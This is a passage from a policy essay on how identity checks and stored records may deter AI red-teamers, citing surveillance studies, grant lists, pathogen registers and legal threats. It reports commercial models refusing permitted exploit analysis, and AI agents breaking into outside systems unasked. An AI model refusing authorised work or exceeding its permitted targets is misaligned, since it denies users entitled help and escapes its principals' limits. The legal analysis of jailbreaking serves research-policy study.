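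Stoycheff tested the "spiral of silence", the theory that people keep quiet when they believe most others disagree with them, which makes their view look even rarer. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions* (2016), knowing about surveillance and accepting it as necessary both changed how people's willingness to speak related to what they thought the majority believed. Elektor reports that people who supported surveillance spoke up more when they were in the majority and less when they were in the minority. People who merely tolerated it showed the same pattern, though less strongly, and the two groups made up most of the sample.

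The reminder therefore didn't silence everyone equally, and among people who felt that others agreed with them, it was associated with more willingness to speak. The people most affected were those who thought the government was right to watch, rather than civil libertarians. For AI research, this suggests that support for identity checks is a poor guide to whom they will deter. A biosecurity researcher may approve of recording questions about pathogens and, for that reason, feel uneasy about asking an unusual one.

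The experiment had a real comparison group, which the Wikipedia study lacked. But it measured what people said they would do after reading an invented post, and its few hundred participants form small groups once divided by attitude and by majority or minority opinion. People who comment on Facebook are also speaking in front of friends, so the results may not tell us much about private questions to an AI.

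Penney's 2017 survey, *Internet Surveillance, Regulation, and Chilling Effects Online*, asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to a vague statute, to surveillance and to a personal legal threat. About six in ten said that government surveillance would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online. Women and younger people reported stronger effects. Some also said they would hold back if someone they knew received a legal notice.

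Six in ten people expected to change their behaviour, but when the surveillance turned out to be real, sensitive Google searches fell by between 5 and 10 percent. The two numbers measure different things, since one counts people and the other counts searches, and someone who is "less likely" to write about a topic may still write about it. Even so, surveys of this kind are better for comparing threats with each other than for predicting how much activity will stop.

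### Real names in South Korea

In all of these studies people learned that the government might be watching, but nobody asked them for their names. South Korea, by contrast, required large websites from 2007 to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. Users could still post under a nickname, but the site's operator knew who they were, and the police could ask the operator for their names. Customers of an AI company that checks passports are in a similar position.

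The government wanted to reduce abuse, but the measured drop was tiny. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that abusive comments fell by about 0.9 percentage points in a year, from 13.9 percent of all comments in 2007. This before-and-after comparison can't show whether the rule caused the drop. It also measures only the share of comments that were abusive, so if honest and abusive users had left in equal proportions, the percentage would have stayed the same while the discussion shrank.

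Some of the activity moved elsewhere. In 2009 Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube instead of verifying its users, but Koreans could restore both by choosing another country in their settings. In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the verification rule, finding that illegal postings had not meaningfully decreased and that users had gone to foreign sites. By then the stored identities had also become a security risk. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million people from the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld.

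The court's finding about foreign sites matters for AI because it describes users moving elsewhere, and a researcher today can switch just as easily to open-weight models. But the finding doesn't show how many users kept commenting abroad and how many gave up.

### Age checks on pornography sites

American age-verification laws allow a cleaner measurement of displacement. Since January 2023, a growing number of states have brought in laws like the Texas one that the Supreme Court upheld in Paxton. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, David Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in those states with searches in states that had no such law. For each state with a law, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other states whose searches had followed the same path before the law. The estimated effect is the gap between the state and its synthetic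 control afterwards. They preregistered the analysis, publishing their plan before they had the results, so they couldn't pick a method to suit the results.

Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that obeyed the laws, had fallen 51 percent. Searches for XVideos, a large site that did not, had risen 48 percent, and searches for VPNs had risen 24 percent. A VPN hides a user's location, so someone in Texas can appear to be in a state without the law.

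The changes for the two sites are about twice the 24 percent fall that Penney measured on Wikipedia, and roughly five to ten times the fall in sensitive Google searches after the leaks. They are inflated because Pornhub blocked visitors from many of the states instead of checking their age, so some people who stopped searching for it never had the chance to show a document. They are also inflated because users could easily switch to another site that offered much the same thing. A virologist who wants the best available model may not find such a close substitute.

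The study is strong evidence that many people will go elsewhere when a site asks for identification, but it doesn't measure how many gave up pornography altogether. Each of the three percentages is a change in searches for one term, from a different starting point, so they can't be added together. Someone who already had a VPN or typed in a site's address wouldn't appear in any of them.

### Which studies come closest to AI use

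The table lists the six sources of evidence by how closely each resembles the case at issue, starting with the closest. In that case, a verified person types private questions into a system that stores them, and officials may later get the record.

| Evidence | What resembles identity-linked AI use | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues on age checks | People had to prove something about themselves before a lawful, private activity | No stored questions, and Texas banned keeping the identity data |
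| South Korea's real-name rule | A company held a verified identity that the police could request | The comments were public |
| Marthews and Tucker on Google | Private questions on sensitive subjects, within reach of the government | No identity check |
| Penney on Wikipedia | Private reading on sensitive subjects | No identity check, and readers typed no questions of their own |
| Penney's 2017 survey | It compared government surveillance with threats to a named person | Imagined situations |
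| Stoycheff's experiment | A reminder that the government might be watching | Stated willingness to comment in front of friends |

The table's order has little to do with the quality of the research. Stoycheff's experiment is last although it had the best control over who received the warning, and South Korea is near the top despite its crude figures.

None of the six studies involved a chatbot, and none varied only whether the government could obtain a record. The Snowden studies do not separate the fear of a stored record from the fear of live interception or from the effect of the news itself. The age-check study does not separate reluctance to show a document from the nuisance of doing so. To isolate the effect of government retention, an experimenter could give every participant the same chatbot and identity check, tell half that only the company would keep the log and the other half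 that a federal agency would also keep a copy, and compare the questions they asked.

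## Evidence from scientists and security researchers

Researchers could react either more or less strongly to a record of their AI use than the public did after the Snowden leaks. Someone who stops reading about bombs on Wikipedia loses very little, but a scientist who drops a subject may waste years of training and a half-finished project, so she has good reason to carry on even if she is nervous. She may also have a university lawyer who can tell her whether her fears are realistic. On the other hand, her name is already attached to her work, and her career depends on funders, employers and companies that can hurt her without going to court.

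### Scientists named on a congressional list

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Four were for studies of sexual behaviour. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. In October, members of Congress asked the NIH's director to justify ten grants. The next day a committee staffer who meant to send him the details mistakenly sent a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists, most of them studying sex, drug use and other behaviour related to HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list.

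Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore the document. The NIH reviewed every grant anyway and defended them all, and nobody lost funding. The scientists had been named in public but suffered no formal penalty.

Two to three years after the scientists' grants came under attack, Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, asked them what they had done in response. She interviewed 30 of them, then sent a survey to all 162, and 82 completed it.

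| What scientists said they had done because of the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from later NIH applications | 51% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Dropped studies or decided not to renew them | 17% |
| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% |
| Changed career or left the country | 4 people |

The most common response was to disguise the work. Scientists deleted words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from titles and abstracts, often on the advice of NIH staff. One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Most considered such changes cosmetic, but one interviewee said that following the staff's suggestions honestly could mean doing a different project.

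Kempner writes in the abstract that a quarter of the scientists eliminated whole topics. That figure includes the 7 percent who reframed their studies, so 17 percent is a better estimate of how many dropped topics. The topics they avoided included abortion, condom use and the sexual health of adolescents. Of the four people who changed careers, two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one went abroad and one left academic research.

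Very few could give up NIH funding, because only federal grants were large enough for the projects they wanted to run. All but eight had already applied to the NIH again. This may explain why only 34 percent thought their own chances of funding had suffered, although 71 percent agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect. Kempner suggests that they felt safe because they had already censored themselves.

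The attack also made some scientists more determined. About 10 percent felt proud to be on the list, and another 37 percent felt a mixture of pride, anxiety and anger. Even those who felt proud censored their applications. Kempner found no sign that tenure or seniority distinguished scientists who held back from those who felt emboldened. If fear of punishment were the only reason for holding back, tenured professors should have done it less, but 82 people are too few to rule out such a difference.

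The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these scientists would have changed subject anyway. It also relies on the scientists' memories and their own explanations of their choices. Three scientists refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to talk, so the sample could be biased in either direction. Kempner also couldn't check the answers by searching the NIH's grants database for a drop in sensitive projects, because the scientists had removed the words she would have searched for.

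Most of the scientists assumed that the Coalition had found them through keyword searches of that same public database, which the NIH had published so that people could see what it funded. A company's stored prompts could threaten a virologist in the same way if a hostile group searched them, even if she thought little of them when she typed them.

### Registering people who handle pathogens

The US government keeps a register of named researchers who may work with certain pathogens and toxins, legally called select agents. The rules began after Larry Wayne Harris, who had ties to a white supremacist group, used a faked laboratory letterhead to order plague bacteria by post in 1995. From 1997, laboratories that sent or received select agents had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

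In 2001 someone killed five people by mailing anthrax spores to American addresses. The FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax, but the list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that hadn't moved its samples didn't have to register. Congress closed that gap with laws in 2001 and 2002. The FBI eventually identified the culprit as Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute for 30 years. Registered researchers therefore had reason to expect investigators to consult the register and treat the people on it as possible suspects.

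Morse (2015) describes the vetting process in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* A laboratory must send the health department and the attorney general the names and fingerprints of anyone who needs access. The attorney general's staff check for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and the CDC then grants or refuses access. By the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities had approval. Morse worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original framework, so he had some stake in defending it.

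This government-retained record is much closer to a state list of AI users than anything in the Snowden studies. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) found that scientists published more papers a year on anthrax and Ebola after 2002. More people wrote them, and newcomers joined the field faster. More institutions took part, and they collaborated more. If such a list drove researchers away, the number of papers should have fallen.

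The field had also become much less efficient. Dias and colleagues divided the number of papers by US research funding, and did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover. The averages come from CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010), a bulletin on infectious disease research, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Subject of the papers | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper afterwards |
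|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times as high |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times as high |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times as high |

### Why output rose while efficiency fell

The number of papers equals funding multiplied by papers produced per dollar, and the government greatly increased biodefence funding after the anthrax letters. If, hypothetically, annual funding for anthrax research rose from $2 million to $20 million while papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3, scientists would publish 60 papers a year instead of 34. Judged by the number of papers, the field would appear to be thriving, even though each paper cost nearly six times as much.

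Dias and colleagues estimated that the cost of select-agent research rose two- to fivefold, but research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive. If select-agent costs would have risen as much as those for *Klebsiella* without the rules, the rules account for a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures probably overstate the rules' effect. Morse points out that the study ignored changes in the kind of research scientists were doing, including expensive animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants. And because papers appear years after the funding arrives, a sudden increase in funding makes a field look inefficient for a while. Dias and colleagues couldn't correct for this because they couldn't match individual grants to papers.

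Scientists did describe real burdens. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that everyone she interviewed complained about paperwork. Some said their work took twice as long, and money meant for research went to guards, cameras and walls. In 1998, Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, waited about a month for clearance to enter a top-security laboratory. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months of checks and medical and psychological tests to enter a laboratory one security level lower.

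In the earlier model of a researcher's decision, delays and paperwork raise c, the burden of compliance, while fear of a wrongful accusation raises p. Most of the complaints were about c. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the system. Many still worried that an accidental breach of the rules would damage their careers, which seems to have bothered them more than having their names on file. But the survey would have missed anyone who had already left because of the checks.

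More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up research on select agents rather than comply with the laws. Turnover also rose among authors in this field, but not among those studying *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that many of the newcomers who soon left may have been graduate students who changed subject after finishing their degrees. The rise in turnover is therefore ambiguous, but it shows that counting authors can hide departures when others are arriving.

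Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, gathered accounts from inside institutions. Some institutions had cut the number of people with access and accepted fewer visiting scientists, because every extra person needed vetting. Others had stopped select-agent research entirely. Scientists who faced long delays sometimes switched to topics the rules didn't cover, and some resented the intrusive personal checks. Berger and colleagues spoke to too few people to estimate how often this happened, and they found almost no figures elsewhere.

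The evidence on foreign collaboration shows why the register shouldn't be blamed for every change. Joint papers between American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola, and for anthrax they declined only in research that didn't involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. If vetting had caused the decline, the decline should have appeared first in work with the live bacteria, which the rules restrict most.

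### Asking companies for permission to test

Security researchers who look for flaws in other people's products have mostly worried about companies rather than the state. A manufacturer can accuse them of violating its terms of service, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US anti-hacking law) or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (which bans bypassing digital locks). One precaution is to ask for permission first.

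Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, examined whether companies would let researchers test the security of their products if asked. They recruited two academics and two independent researchers, all with good reputations, to write to 75 makers of consumer products such as printers, drones and smart toys, each time asking to test a named product. If a company wanted details, the researchers replied from a prepared set of answers. They declined to talk by phone so that every company got roughly the same information.

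Gamero-Garrido and colleagues excluded companies that might never have received the request and those where the exchange broke down, usually over a phone call. The remaining 53 companies granted 13 of 33 requests from academics (39 percent) and 2 of 20 from independent researchers (10 percent), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With every company included, the rates are 34 percent and 5 percent.

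Companies usually ignored the independent researchers rather than refusing them, and all five outright refusals went to academics. Of the 15 companies that gave permission, 13 imposed conditions. Most of the 15 wanted advance warning of any findings, four wanted editorial control over what the researchers published, and two required a confidentiality agreement.

Affiliation probably explains much of the gap, but four people are a small sample for comparing two professions. A company might have recognised one professor's name, for example. The American independent researcher also chose not to send follow-up letters by post, although the European one sent 17 and got no replies. The experiment shows that giving a real name helps much less without an institutional affiliation, but it can't show the effect of anonymity because all four gave their real names.

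Three other researchers agreed to take part in the experiment and then withdrew. Two of them feared retaliation from companies that they dealt with or that helped fund their work. Like the three scientists who refused to talk to Kempner, they are missing from the results.

### What researchers do when they fear a lawsuit

Surveys of security researchers have produced very different estimates of how much legal fear matters. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports a 2016 survey by volunteers from companies, civil society and the research community. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had brought the volunteers together. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues ran their own survey alongside the permission experiment. The newest survey is in *Under Pressure* (2026), by the security journalists Doe and Whittaker.

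| Survey | Who answered | Fear and threats | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 414 researchers | 60% said possible legal threats made them hesitate to report a flaw | 4% usually kept flaws to themselves |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 researchers | 49% had feared legal action and 22% had received a threat | Over 38% had avoided a target because of legal concerns |
| Doe and Whittaker | 90 researchers and 22 journalists | 52% of the researchers had received a legal threat | 44% of all respondents said fear of threats had affected their work |

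The 4 percent and the 38 percent may both be right, because they measure different decisions. The NTIA group asked what people usually did with a flaw they had already found, and 92 percent reported it to the maker or to an intermediary. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked whether people had ever decided not to study a product. A researcher who avoids litigious companies but promptly reports everything she finds elsewhere would count as deterred only in the second survey.

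The summary of the NTIA survey also overstates its most quoted number, 60 percent, which it describes as the share of researchers who might not work with a company because of legal threats. The survey question was only about which "reasons for hesitation" occurred to them, and people can hesitate and still report a flaw.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues took more care to avoid prompting respondents to think of lawsuits. They first asked about five possible reasons for not studying a product, in random order, including legal concerns, a lack of computing equipment and the time the work would take. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly about legal concerns as about the other four reasons on average. Opinion was also more divided on legal concerns, with more people at both extremes.

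The 38 percent is a share of people rather than of research, so someone who skipped one product in a ten-year career counts the same as someone who left the field. About half of those who had feared legal action said this had stopped or changed a project, which is roughly a quarter of all respondents. Only 8 percent of the people invited are in the sample, and those with relevant experiences to report were probably the most willing to reply.

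The researchers' comments describe nearly all the responses in the earlier model. Some avoided companies known for making threats. One wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade", and another destroyed their notes. Some published anonymously or passed their findings to a journalist. Others resisted, including one who took a threat as an attempt to scare them into silence and did "the exact opposite".

American law became less restrictive for researchers after the first two surveys. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) recounts that the Supreme Court narrowed the anti-hacking law in 2021, and that in 2022 the Justice Department announced a policy of not charging good-faith security research under it. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 52 percent of researchers had received legal threats, compared with 22 percent in 2017. The difference doesn't show that threats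 became more common, because Doe and Whittaker recruited through their own websites and social media with an advertisement about threats. They also asked about people's whole careers, so many of the incidents may predate the reforms.

Of the people in Doe and Whittaker's survey who received a legal threat, 63 percent didn't retract or change their work, and 73 percent consulted a lawyer. Some of those who did retract had no choice, because their employer made the decision for them to avoid a lawsuit. Others gave in because they had nobody to defend them. Some people who had never received a threat credited anonymity, or publishing under their institution's name instead of their own.

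Park and Thomas (2026) examined such decisions in more depth in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*. They interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. The interviews are more useful for showing what people feared and what they did about it than for showing how common legal risk is, because the researchers had all faced it.

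Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* that contract law came up far more often than hacking law. Useful tests often break a website's terms of service, and a company can enforce those terms without involving a prosecutor. Some researchers also worried about being accused of fraud because they had used invented identities, for instance to test how a platform treats users with different profiles. Compulsory identity checks would make that kind of test much harder, even for researchers unafraid of legal consequences.

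Researchers got less help from their institutions than the permission experiment might suggest. Their experiences with university lawyers were more negative than positive, and one researcher warned that these lawyers "are there to protect the university". People who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry. Researchers who hired their own lawyers were overwhelmingly pleased with the result, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary by the advocacy group disclose.io.

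Some of the researchers had kept the flaws they found to themselves, a practice Park and Thomas call stockpiling. Three said someone had offered them "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence. Disclose.io says stockpiling is happening "at scale", but 36 interviews can't establish that. Even a few cases matter, because a stockpile makes a researcher's notes worth stealing.

### Flaws reported to the Chinese state

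Under rules China introduced in September 2021, a company that learns of a software flaw in a product it supplies there must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, which is usually long before a fix is ready. The rules encourage researchers to report flaws to the ministry but don't require it. Researchers may tell the maker of a foreign product about a flaw, but must not give unpublished details to any other foreign organisation or person.

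This gives researchers a reason to stay silent that is largely missing from the American surveys. A researcher might trust the company and not fear a lawsuit, but still worry that if they report a flaw under these rules, the state will use it to break into other people's computers before anyone fixes it.

Leaving the ministry out also carries a penalty. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud followed good practice by telling the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that much of the internet relied on. The following month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't informed it promptly.

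The new rules' effect on reports to foreign companies is hard to isolate. Companies such as Microsoft publicly credit the people who report flaws, so anyone can count the Chinese names before and after September 2021. But the United States had put trade restrictions on Qihoo 360, one of China's leading security firms, in 2020, and Chinese teams had largely stopped attending foreign hacking contests in 2018 under pressure from their government. Either could have reduced reports even without the new rules. A researcher could also keep reporting but ask not to be named, which would lower the count of Chinese names but not the number of reports. Separating these explanations would require the companies' private records of who reported what.

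### The four cases compared

| Case | What the record contained | Who held it | What researchers feared | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional list | Names and topics of funded studies | The NIH, then activists and Congress | Losing future grants | Half changed their wording and 17% dropped studies |
| Select agents | Names, fingerprints and permission to handle pathogens | Federal health and justice officials | Delay, loss of access and penalties for mistakes | Papers and authors increased, but so did costs and turnover |
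| Legal threats | The researcher's own report or publication | The company whose product she tested | Lawsuits, prosecution and legal bills | Many avoided some targets, but most reported what they found |
| China's rules | Details of unfixed flaws | An industry ministry | Punishment for bypassing the ministry, or misuse of the flaw | Unclear, because sanctions and other limits came earlier |

The two cases in which the state recorded researchers' work turned out very differently. Registered pathogen scientists received a large amount of new funding and couldn't legally do the same work anywhere else in the country. The scientists on the congressional list received nothing in return for their exposure, and they could change their subject by rewriting an application. Independent AI testers resemble the second group more, because they can easily switch to a less sensitive question and nobody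 pays them extra to accept an identity check. A penetration tester who gets a more capable model in return for showing her passport is more like the pathogen scientists.

One scientist made her application look harmless by replacing "sex workers" with "women at risk". AI testers could copy this kind of disguise only at some risk, because a red-teamer who rewords a request for attack code makes her log look more like an attacker's.

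Companies' preference for academics probably carries over to AI testing. Verifying a tester's identity doesn't give her a university affiliation, and the independent researchers in the permission experiment got almost no replies even though they were named and had good reputations. The importance of contracts should carry over too, because anyone who tests a commercial AI model has accepted its terms of service.

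The high rate of reporting in the NTIA survey is a less reliable guide. A researcher who finds a flaw in a printer at home can consider the legal risk before deciding whether to tell the manufacturer, which knows nothing about her until she does. She can also report through an intermediary without giving her name. By the time a verified tester of a hosted AI model finds a flaw, the company already has her prompts and can find out her name. Researchers in all three surveys used or wanted anonymity as protection, and 14 percent of those in the NTIA survey preferred it. With verified accounts, they would have to decide whether to take the risk before they start testing, so more of the deterrent effect would probably be on testing rather than reporting.

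## The risks AI testers already face, and what a name adds

The easiest way for an AI company to stop a tester is to close her account. It can also sue her, and prosecutors can bring charges under laws on hacking, copyright and child abuse images. There is some public evidence of suspensions, but not much. There appears to be no public case of an AI company suing someone, or a prosecutor charging someone, for testing the company's model in good faith. Identity verification makes some of these risks much worse and barely affects others.

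### Losing an account

Red-teaming breaks most usage policies almost by definition, because testing whether a model will write hate speech requires asking it to. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the published research on jailbreaks. The terms let companies close a tester's account for such research, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

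Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't count the cases or check what the researchers had been doing. They describe one case, that of their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who had helped show that Midjourney's model copied existing images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions soon cost a user hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it harder to open a new account.

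Researchers seem to have feared punishment more often than they received it. Longpre and colleagues reported that many researchers were wary of red-teaming OpenAI's models even though the company often enforced its policy loosely. Stanford HAI stated in 2025 that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. Its brief summarises the work of Longpre and colleagues, so it adds no new cases, and the handful of cases they mention can't show how often suspensions happen.

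The account suspension rate among AI testers is unknown, since no survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured it. Doe and Whittaker's survey, which ran from December 2025 to January 2026, comes closest, but it covered threats and didn't single out AI testers.

More recent complaints concern refusals. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in a Russian security news article, *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, that commercial models could refuse to analyse how to exploit a flaw even when the product's owner had given the researcher permission. A refusal is less serious than a ban, because the researcher keeps her account and can ask something else. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* concerns researchers who lost access, but Anthropic suspected that the work itself was dangerous, so the case is not evidence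 that the company punishes people for testing its safeguards.

### Breach of contract

A company's terms of service are a contract, and violating its usage policy breaches that contract. The company could sue for damages, but it would normally have to prove a loss, and forty prompts from a paying customer cost it almost nothing. Suing someone who had just reported a flaw would also make the company look bad.

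Some companies have threatened users in their terms. Midjourney warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues saw this as part of an effort to deter people from studying whether models copy protected work. Meta's Llama 2 licence ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

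A tester may also struggle to tell what she has agreed to. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) found that Google had separate terms for the Gemini API (which programmers use to send requests to the model) and for its APIs in general, plus a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. The study called Google's terms broad and vague. Vague terms give the company more room to object to a test.

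### The hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access and obtain information. People who suffer certain losses can also sue under it. A tester who pays for a chatbot has permission to use it. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they obtain information from areas that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Breaking the company's policy by getting a model to write malware is therefore probably not a federal hacking crime. Getting it to reveal another customer's files would be much riskier, because the tester had no right to see them.

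Prosecutors must also be ready to show that the defendant "was aware of the facts" that made the access unauthorised, according to Justice Department guidance quoted in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). A tester who honestly believed that the files were dummy data would have a good answer to the charge.

The law is a greater concern for people who use a model to test somebody else's system. A penetration tester's client gives her permission to attack a list of machines. She may hand the job to an AI agent, a model that carries out many steps by itself, and the agent may attack a machine that isn't on the list. Leonard Bailey, who once ran the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop that under current law he wouldn't consider a CFAA charge for the recent cases in which AI companies' own agents broke into outside systems without being told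 to. The same reasoning should help a tester whose agent left the list by accident, but not one who saw it happen and let the agent continue.

AI companies have accused people who probe their models of hacking. In early 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss The New York Times' copyright claims, alleging that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. OpenAI did not sue the newspaper for hacking. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI image models that Microsoft hosted. Its claims included violations of the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The defendants had allegedly used stolen customer credentials and sold access to others, so the case is little guide to the legal risk for a tester who uses her own account and reports what she finds.

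### Section 1201

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Lawmakers had measures such as DVD encryption in mind. The law doesn't fit a model's refusal well, because a refusal usually prevents the model from writing something new and doesn't block access to an existing work. A company might argue that the model's software is a copyrighted work and that the safeguards control access to it. It would have a better case against a tester who got past a login or extracted protected files.

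Longpre and colleagues treat section 1201 mainly as a source of civil lawsuits. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so it might worry a freelancer who sells her findings more than it worries a hobbyist. Other researchers took the threat seriously enough to seek an exemption for studies of bias in generative AI. Even so, a lawsuit over an ordinary jailbreak looks very unlikely, because the company's legal argument would be doubtful and it could simply ban the user instead.

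### Images of child sexual abuse

A tester's honest purpose helps her under the hacking law, but it helps her much less under laws on child sexual abuse material. If she tests whether an image model's safeguards prevent it from making such material and the safeguards fail, she has made the material herself. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be illegal in some places even when the user is red-teaming, particularly with systems that generate images or video.

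US law treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from an image of a real child engaged in sexually explicit conduct. A separate obscenity law makes it a crime to knowingly produce, receive or possess obscene images of child sexual abuse, even if the child doesn't exist. The obscenity law also covers attempts, so a tester could be at risk even if the model's safeguards blocked the image. Britain criminalises making an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child. Testers of text-only models face less risk under these laws, which mainly concern pictures.

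A tester also can't report this kind of flaw in the usual way. Saving the image as evidence counts as possession, and emailing it to the company counts as distribution. US law gives people a narrow defence against some possession charges if they have fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but a systematic test could easily produce three or more.

Prosecutors enforce these laws against people who want the images. In 2024 they charged a Wisconsin man with using the image model Stable Diffusion to make obscene pictures of children. No public case appears to involve a safety tester. But American online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which makes the reports available to police. A company therefore couldn't promise a tester that the police wouldn't get involved, even if it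 believed the tester's explanation.

### Ten state bills and the incentive to refuse

State laws on AI safety could also make models refuse more requests from legitimate researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills apply to large developers, which must, for example, publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. None of the bills regulates security researchers or creates a new offence for them, but they also don't protect researchers who use a model in good faith.

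Disclose.io worries that a developer with a legal duty to reduce cyberattack risk has one more reason to refuse a request that could come from either an attacker or a tester. It labels this an inference, because no bill requires such refusals. Most of the bills also give the developer no reason to check whether the user has permission before refusing.

The bills are aimed at disasters. Michigan's bill and one of the two from Illinois concern events that kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. California's law and those modelled on it use a threshold of 50 people or the same amount of damage. No authorised test would cause harm on that scale, and Disclose.io accepts that, read literally, the bills don't cover ordinary vulnerability research. But it argues that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory contribute to a disaster. An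 attacker trying to shut down a power grid and a tester hired by the grid's owner may both ask a model to analyse the same scan.

This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is happening. AI companies refused requests for attack code before anyone drafted these bills, and only California's law was in force when Antipov reported on refusals in July 2026. Researchers could send the same test requests to a model before and after a new law took effect, but companies update their models and filters so often that the law's influence would be hard to isolate. A developer's safety plan that cited a state law as the reason for a filter would be stronger evidence.

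Developers must plan for whatever the legislation defines as a risk, so its wording matters. Michigan's bill covers an attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model, and doesn't distinguish a criminal from a penetration tester with a signed contract. California's law covers a model that carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This excludes a tester who directs each step herself, but could include an automated scanner that she leaves running unattended overnight.

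Connecticut's law, which Disclose.io recommends as a model, counts access as a cyberattack only if the person lacked permission or exceeded it, and the access damages data or a system or makes them unavailable. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack, however much the model does by itself. A developer in Connecticut can still refuse to help with the test, because the definition only removes authorised tests from the risks the developer must reduce. To help, the developer would have to ask for proof that the tester has permission or take her word for it.

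Connecticut's definition helps people who test other organisations' systems more than people who test the AI model itself. A bank can authorise an attack on its own network, but a jailbreak can be authorised only by the AI company, whose terms often forbid it. Most jailbreaks wouldn't meet the definition anyway, since they don't damage data or make a system unavailable.

The state definitions may not last. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. The bill does not protect security research. It had no hearing scheduled when Disclose.io published its analysis in late August.

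### The Senate proposal on AI agents

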